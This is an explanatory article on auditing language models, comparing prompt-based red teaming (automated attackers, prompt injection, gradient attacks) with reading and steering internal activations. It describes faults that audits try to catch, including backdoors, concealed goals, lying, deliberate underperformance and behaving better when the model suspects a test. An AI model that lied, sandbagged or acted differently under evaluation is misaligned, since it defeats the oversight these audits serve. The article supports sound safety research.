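# Auditing the internal activations of deployed language models alongside prompt-based red teaming

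## Prompt-based red teaming, activations and levels of access

Prompt-based red teaming and activation auditing are two ways of testing a large language model. A red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and judges it by its outputs alone. In an activation audit, the auditor reads or alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to answer a specific question, such as whether the model is lying or still holds information that its developer tried to remove. Red teaming is more common and requires only the ability to send prompts. Activation audits require much deeper access and are mainly used to look for faults that might not show in a transcript.

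### How a model turns text into activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that researchers still use. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation back.

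A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. It can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the step from layer ℓ to the next, for the token at position t, as

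$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))$$

where r is the residual stream. The formula is a simplification. It omits, for instance, the rescaling of the vector before each part reads it. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token from them. Then it repeats the whole process with the new token on the end.

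An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token, usually extracted from the residual stream. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers and a vector of 8,192 numbers at each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Saving the residual stream after every layer would therefore yield about 655,000 numbers per token. Someone reading the transcript sees one token at that position, from a vocabulary of 128,000.

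Elhage and colleagues point out that layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. This gives an auditor many places to look. Rotating the whole vector space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect any single number in the stream to stand for anything. Researchers instead look for a direction, a weighted combination of all the numbers, that rises and falls with some property, such as whether a sentence is true. The stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

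### What prompt-based red teaming does

In manual red teaming, people write to the model and try to make it fail. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 paper on red teaming by crowdworkers, tallies the harms in a labelled sample of about 3% of the attempts. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Attacks aimed at non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. The attempts varied in quality, and some workers, who had an incentive to finish as many tasks as possible, reused a single template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter for many targets and letters.

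Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model could write attacks on another. Standard attack suites with automatic grading followed, as *AdversaBench* (2026) recounts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI, which trained a model specifically to attack other models. The attacker drafts an attack in a file, sends it to the target, receives the target's response and feedback from judge models, then edits the draft and tries again. The targets trained alongside the attacker, which was rewarded for causing a valid failure, while the targets were rewarded for resisting and still finishing their task. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors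 had.

Other automated tools look for misbehaviour that the user never requested. In Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, a tester model plays the user and simulates the tools through a long conversation, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception and similar traits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results on 181 starting scenarios. Two models took turns as the tester and three served as judges, so each target received 1,086 sets of scores. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026.

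Some attackers use a model's internals to search for effective prompts. GCG, a well-known method, uses the model's gradients (measures of how small changes to the input would shift the output) to find a string of characters to add to a request. This still counts as prompt-based red teaming because the attack is a prompt and is judged by the model's output.

It is hard to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful, and the evaluator may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, another language model or a person. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models had produced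 under GCG attack. The success rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3 according to one human annotator's labels, while the evaluators' estimates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

Two evaluators ranked the models' safety in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 3 the safer model, but it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on that model, mostly ones that produced fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 less safe, largely because it flagged refusals to requests about bombs and weapons. Only the difference between models measured by the moderation tool remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The success rate also depends on the cutoff used. When a judge model graded responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or above counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

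Some of this is error, but some of it comes from evaluators answering different questions, such as whether the model did what the request asked or whether the output could hurt anyone. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which complied in a sense but posed no danger to the public. Wan and colleagues recommend that red teams state which question they are answering, along with the judge's prompt, version and cutoff. Without those details, success rates are of little use for comparing two models.

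### Levels of access

The standard terms for levels of access come from software testing and security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and matched each level to the techniques it permits.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written prompts, automated attackers that learn only from replies |
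| Grey-box | Outputs plus some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by probabilities, finer estimates of how likely a behaviour is |
| White-box | Full activations and weights | Reading and altering activations, gradient-based attacks, unrestricted fine-tuning |

Papers draw the line between black-box and grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count a limited view of activations as grey-box, and Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's access black-box although GPT-Red often receives token probabilities. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen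 and Ho, 2026) instead orders access by level, from the output to token probabilities, then the last hidden layer, then one layer deeper at a time. An audit report can avoid the problem by listing what the auditor received.

Casper and colleagues add two categories. With "de facto" white-box access, an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

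The audits a party can run depend on its access to the model. A developer has the weights and training data of its own models and can record any activation. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also read and alter every activation, but it usually knows far less about how the developer trained the model. A customer who uses a model through an API, the interface through which software sends prompts and receives replies, sees text and perhaps token probabilities. That customer can red-team the model as much as budget and terms of service allow, but cannot audit its activations without the developer's help. Outside auditors and regulators have the access that the developer grants or the law requires.

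### Faults to look for

Eight kinds of fault are useful for comparing the two approaches. They differ a good deal in how much of the evidence for them appears in the model's output.

- Harmful compliance: the model helps with a request that it should refuse. Here the output is the fault, so a tester who finds the right prompt sees it directly.
- Backdoors: a behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A tester who never hits on the trigger sees a normal model, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.
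- Concealed goals: training has given the model an aim that it does not disclose. Outputs may show the symptoms and not the cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test model in which one hidden motive produced dozens of oddities, from chocolate in every recipe to requests for tips.
- Lying: the model asserts something false although it can produce the right answer in other circumstances. Fact-checking catches the falsehood but cannot by itself tell a lie from a mistake, and Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that existing detectors fail on some lies, especially where the transcript gives nothing away.
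- Withheld ability: the model scores below what it can do. A low score looks the same either way, though Charnock and colleagues note that written reasoning can help to tell underperformance from a real limit.
- Evaluation awareness: the model recognises that it is being tested, and may behave better for that reason. Some models say so in their reasoning. In one coding test, however, Anthropic found signs of it in 16% of cases by translating activations into words, a method that sometimes invents details, although Claude had never mentioned it.
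- Hidden dependence on protected attributes: a person's race or sex, for example, sways a decision. Comparing outputs for matched cases can expose this, but a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning underneath, as Casper and colleagues warn.
- Knowledge that "unlearning" only hid: a developer trains a model to forget something, and the model stops giving the answer but keeps the information. Ordinary questions then suggest success. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, could still decode the forgotten data from activations, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports the same pattern for various unlearning methods on three benchmarks.

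### One-off audits and continuous monitoring

An audit examines a particular version of a model over a limited period and reaches a conclusion. Continuous monitoring checks the service's traffic as it arrives. The same detector can serve both purposes, but a monitor has to keep up with every user, while an auditor can spend hours on one suspicious transcript.

Audit conclusions also become outdated as developers update models and the software around them, and as people find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, go further and treat auditing itself as continually estimating how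 likely a system is to be breaking its constraints, using statistical methods.

### Two measures of a detector

Most detectors give each case a score, and researchers usually summarize the scores' quality with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

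Suppose a lie detector scores four lies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Using the detector requires a threshold. At 0.5, it catches three of the four lies and wrongly flags one of the five honest answers, so the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, is 20%. At 0.75, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the detector catches only two lies. The AUROC is 0.85 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold.

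An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares a model that never learned certain facts with models built to still encode those facts in their lower layers but no longer give them as answers. Internal tests distinguished the two kinds of model with AUROCs between 0.65 and 1.00. The probability that each model assigned to the correct answer gave an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17, because the models that hid a fact reliably rated the correct answer as less likely than the model that had never learned it did. In this case, grey-box access to token probabilities was enough to show that something was wrong.

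For a monitor in a working service, the false positive rate often matters more than the AUROC. If 100 of a million daily conversations contain the fault, a monitor that catches 75 of them at a false positive rate of 1% will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The overall rate can also hide differences between groups. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has agreed on the criterion beforehand.

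## Methods for reading and altering activations

A saved activation is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. Auditors have several ways to interpret these numbers, which differ mostly in how much the auditor has to know at the start. A probe can look only for a property of which the auditor already has examples. A sparse autoencoder or an activation explainer may find something that nobody thought to look for, but its output is harder to trust.

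| Method | What someone has to train | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small classifier, from labelled examples | A score for one property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large dictionary, from unlabelled activations | A short list of active features |
| Lens | Nothing, or one averaged matrix per layer | A ranked list of words |
| Activation explainer | One or two language models | Sentences |
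| Steering | Nothing; the vector comes from simple averages | A change in behaviour, or none |
| Model comparison | Nothing, or a shared dictionary | What fine-tuning changed inside the model |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. To build one for lying, an auditor collects texts in which the model lies and texts in which it is honest, and saves an activation h from each at a chosen layer. The auditor then fits one weight for every number in the vector, usually by logistic regression:

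$$p(\text{lie}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight in w, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the lies get probabilities near 1 and the honest answers get probabilities near 0.

A simpler recipe skips the fitting and subtracts one average from another:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{lie}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}$$

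Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that they averaged (3, 2) for lies and (1, 2) for honest answers. The difference in means is then w = (2, 0). An activation's score is its dot product with w. The midpoint of the two averages scores 4, so the auditor treats any activation that scores above 4 as a lie. A new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 5 and is classified as a lie. The 7 has no effect because the two averages have the same second number.

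Logistic regression usually separates the training examples better than the difference in means does, but it is more prone to overfitting. With 8,192 weights and a few hundred examples, it can nearly always separate them perfectly, including by fitting chance patterns, so practitioners add a penalty on large weights.

Both recipes score each token, but the auditor usually wants one score for the whole response. Combining the scores is called pooling, and the choice of method can determine whether a probe works at all. If five tokens in a 200-token response carry a lie and score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1, the mean is only 0.12. Mean pooling would wrongly rank this response below a harmless one that scores 0.15 throughout. Taking the maximum fixes this, but makes false alarms more likely on long texts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a high score, the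 chance of a false alarm is 18% for a harmless response of 200 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. It adds a second vector q, which sets the weight a of each token t:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(w\cdot h_t) + b, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot h_u}}$$

The total s then goes into the logistic formula in place of w·h + b. Training needs labels only for whole responses, so nobody has to mark the tokens where the lie occurs. But the probe has more parameters to fit, and q may give too much weight to tokens peculiar to the training set.

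A high score means that the activation contains information that separates the auditor's two groups of examples, not necessarily that the model is lying. If most of the lies in the training set concern geography and most of the honest answers concern cooking, the probe may be detecting geography. A lie probe may also respond when the model is only reading someone else's false statement. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that probes need carefully chosen data and that they detect correlations rather than the variables that cause behaviour.

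### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, save the activations and train a second network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

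ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary may hold 100,000 features, with fewer than a hundred active on a typical token. Designers have to fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise training could shrink every f and lengthen the columns to match, which would reduce the penalty without reducing the number of active features. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

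The features are initially unlabelled. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it was most active and describes what they have in common. A careful labeller then checks whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text. An auditor who reports that a "deception" feature was active is therefore claiming that the activation had a component along a certain direction, and that a person or model summarised the strongest examples of that direction as deception. The summary may not hold for weaker examples.

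The usual quality scores do not establish whether SAE features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Labels can also mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, features from SAEs trained on language models with random weights got automatic labelling scores similar to those from properly trained models. A high score shows that somebody can describe the feature, and regularities in the text alone can make that possible.

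### Lenses

A lens translates an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into token scores early, to a middle layer, as if no layers remained:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens requires no training. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag, "Canada" might rank high in a middle layer even though the model writes only "Ottawa".

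The method assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the last one. This fails in earlier layers, where the logit lens tends to produce nonsense. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. It starts from a question about cause: if the activation at layer ℓ changed very slightly, how would the final-layer vectors change, at this token and at all later ones? The answer is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. The method averages these matrices over token positions and over a thousand prompts:

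$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t'\ge t$$

The lens then multiplies the activation by J before the usual conversion into words:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell))$$

Without the matrix J, this method is the same as the logit lens. For a model whose vectors have 8,192 numbers, J has about 67 million numbers per layer, but researchers compute it only once.

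A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the particular use of that word in that prompt. Averaging across prompts keeps mostly the general part. Counting the effect on later tokens also lets the lens pick up words the model might say further ahead. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. "Halfway" and "done" ranked high in the lens during the count, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply.

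If "fake" ranks high in the lens's output, activations like this one tend to make the model say "fake", now or later. The word could refer to the test scenario, a banknote in a story or something else in the context, and the auditor has to work out which. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the model's next word.

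Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement called the J++ lens. Some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mainly discard the bad clusters. The lens then filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

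### Activation explainers

An activation explainer returns sentences instead of single words. Anthropic's Activation Oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from and one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by the auditor's question in ordinary language. While the oracle reads the prompt, the software adds each activation to the oracle's residual stream at the matching placeholder, in layer 1.

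Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. Some concern the instructions the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a text is positive. In a third task, the oracle reconstructs the text just before or after the token an activation came from. This task needs no human labelling, so it provides plenty of data. Anthropic trained its oracles on the original models and then used them on fine-tuned copies. One copy had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. To audit this copy, the auditor takes its activations from the token that opens the assistant's turn and asks the oracle what the secret word is.

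Questioning an oracle is much more convenient than training a new probe for every property, but the oracle can make inferences of its own. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has registered several facts about a user without combining them. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine them and answer that the user is Irish, even though the original model never reached that conclusion. The question can also lead an oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simply rewording a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

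A natural language autoencoder, which is the main subject of their paper, does away with the question. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where z is the verbaliser's description and R(z) the reconstructor's result. The verbaliser has the same architecture as the model under study, and the software puts the activation where the embedding of a special token would normally go. The reconstructor is a version of the same model cut off at layer ℓ, with a learned linear map (plus a constant) at the end. For each batch, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation and reinforcement learning favours the ones that led to a small error. The reconstructor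 meanwhile learns by ordinary regression to turn the descriptions back into activations.

A description can score well on the error measure without being true or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would need to attend to in order to continue them, and the researchers train both networks on those summaries. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variation between activations after this stage, and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning. A further penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting point. To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French.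 Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning.

The descriptions still contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

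All these checks rely on claims about the input text, which a researcher can look up. An auditor usually cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against any text. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Text from an explainer is best treated as a lead to follow up with another method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do.

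An explainer's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that the activations don't encode it. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the explanations mentioned a test. In one scenario this produced a lower rate than reading what the model wrote, apparently because the model's remarks about being tested took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, which is another instance of the pooling problem. Some information may also be impossible to put into words, and they suggest a backdoor's trigger as an example.

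### Steering

Steering alters activations while the model runs. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they state that the model is undergoing a test, averages the activations on each side and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{control}}$$

The auditor then adds this vector to the residual stream as the model processes a new prompt,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

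and compares the output with what the model produces when left alone. A positive α pushes towards the property and a negative α away from it. The vector is the same difference in means that can serve as a probe. The pairs should match closely, because any other systematic difference between them, in length or politeness for example, ends up in the vector as well.

Steering strength has to be chosen carefully because a weak intervention may have no effect and a strong one can make the output incoherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled their evaluation-awareness vectors so that a strength of 1 equalled the average length of an activation at the model's middle layer. They mostly used strengths of 0.1 and -0.1, at which the text generally stayed coherent.

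Steering can test whether a direction causes a behaviour because it changes only the activation while the prompt stays the same. A lie probe that has actually learned to recognise long answers might still separate lies from honest answers well, but adding its direction to the activations should not make the model lie. If adding the direction does produce lies, and adding random vectors of the same magnitude does not, then the direction has some influence on lying. The comparison with random vectors is essential because any sufficiently large disturbance changes what a model does.

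In a toy experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a background instruction included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the autoencoder's explanation at one token of the formula and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the vector was more effective than a random one. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it is hard to argue that the vector merely encouraged a particular output. That objection is stronger for an earlier demonstration, in which they steered a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", because "mouse" appeared in the edited text.

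If adding a direction to an activation has a clear effect, this shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but the model may ordinarily produce the behaviour in another way. Auditors can test for this by removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a more precise intervention, which measures how much of two words' directions an activation contains, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

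A failed edit is harder to interpret. The "mouse" edit worked only about half the time, possibly because it targeted the wrong layer, the information was spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction was imperfect. In other cases, a direction may work for detection but not for control. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for probes that detect backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

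### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Fine-tuning usually changes a finished model a little, so an auditor who has both versions can examine only what changed. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools programmers use to review the 50 changed lines of an update instead of the million lines around them.

The simplest comparison feeds the same text to both models and subtracts the activations at each layer and token:

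$$\Delta_\ell(t) = h^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(t) - h^{\text{original}}_\ell(t)$$

The subtraction makes sense because the tuned model inherited its coordinates from the original. Two models trained separately would represent the same information along unrelated directions. Averaging Δ over many ordinary texts removes much of the text-specific variation and leaves any constant shift that fine-tuning introduced. Because the result is a vector, the auditor can read it with a lens, use it for steering or give it to an explainer. Anthropic gave such differences to an Activation Oracle and asked what they meant, although the oracle had been trained only on the original model's activations.

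Most differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original are harmless. A model fine-tuned on medical records will differ in ways related to medicine, whether or not it has also acquired a hidden aim. The comparison also cannot reveal a fault that was already in the original.

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* explains that it learns features shared by the two models, which lets researchers pick out the features that belong to only one. These exclusive features tend to be the hardest to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that they were active more often and mixed more unrelated meanings. Their experiments with small artificial models suggest that the dictionary's limited size is the cause. Because a shared feature helps to reconstruct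 the activations of both models, training favors shared features, and the few exclusive ones have to represent everything left over. Anthropic has since extended this kind of comparison to models with different architectures.

Individual neurons offer another basis for comparison. The MLP part of each layer is a sum over neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(r) = \sum_i a_i(r)\,w_i$$

where the number a is the neuron's activation for the current token and w is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in that proportion. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the original has a counterpart in the same place in the tuned model. The auditor can therefore list the neurons whose weights or activity changed most and look up what each one adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for models with planted backdoors and other trained-in faults.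 They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that look for it in the weights alone.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

For a few years, SAEs were the main hope of researchers who wanted to break a model down into readable parts. The most prominent case against them came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of how well SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts unlike those in the training data. A detector built from SAE features should work well on such prompts if the features correspond to concepts the model uses. It did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which also takes far less compute. The team then lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs.

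Other comparisons from 2025 had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes built on SAE features in difficult settings where the features should have helped. These probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs also seemed promising for finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simple alternatives achieved similar results. For steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

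In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their DeepMind team set aside the goal of reverse-engineering whole models to work on problems where they could measure progress. They advise researchers to start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design more complex methods only after those fail. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods.

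Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these comparisons favour probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples, which probes learn from. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model has no labels. Anthropic, comparing SAEs with its own oracles, notes that a full decomposition can, at least in principle, reveal meaning that nobody thought to ask about. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* leaves open that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. SAEs also provide a check on less constrained methods, since an SAE feature is a simple operation on the activation and has little capacity to add information that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE features to corroborate their autoencoder's explanations.

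A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* raised a different objection, to the demand for early usefulness. The commenter argued that almost nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have failed such a test. That may be true of science in general, but it is little help to someone who has to choose a tool for an audit next month.

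The reply about unknown faults is stronger, but it depends on the dictionary containing the relevant feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps, and in their own audit of a model with a planted fault, access to an SAE did not reliably help. Korznikov and colleagues measured a recovery rate of 7 to 9%, which suggests the same weakness, though their data were artificial. On present evidence, a probe is the better choice for a known property with good examples. An SAE may still suggest something worth testing, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

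In late 2026, several groups posed a more radical challenge to SAEs, arguing that a model's own neurons may be readable enough without a learned dictionary. Researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation for the image model that supplied much of the early evidence. Cammarata attributes the apparent mixing to flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it, but calls the argument a working hypothesis.

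In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neuron activations in an open-weight Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of these activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the rest. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do.

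Much of the apparent confusion about what a neuron represents goes away if researchers look at what it adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

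Researchers have also begun to try neurons on the practical tests where SAEs did badly. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and by what they add, without any training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. This makes them attractive to an auditor with full access to the model but no labels. However, changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and MLP neurons do not capture what attention moves between tokens.

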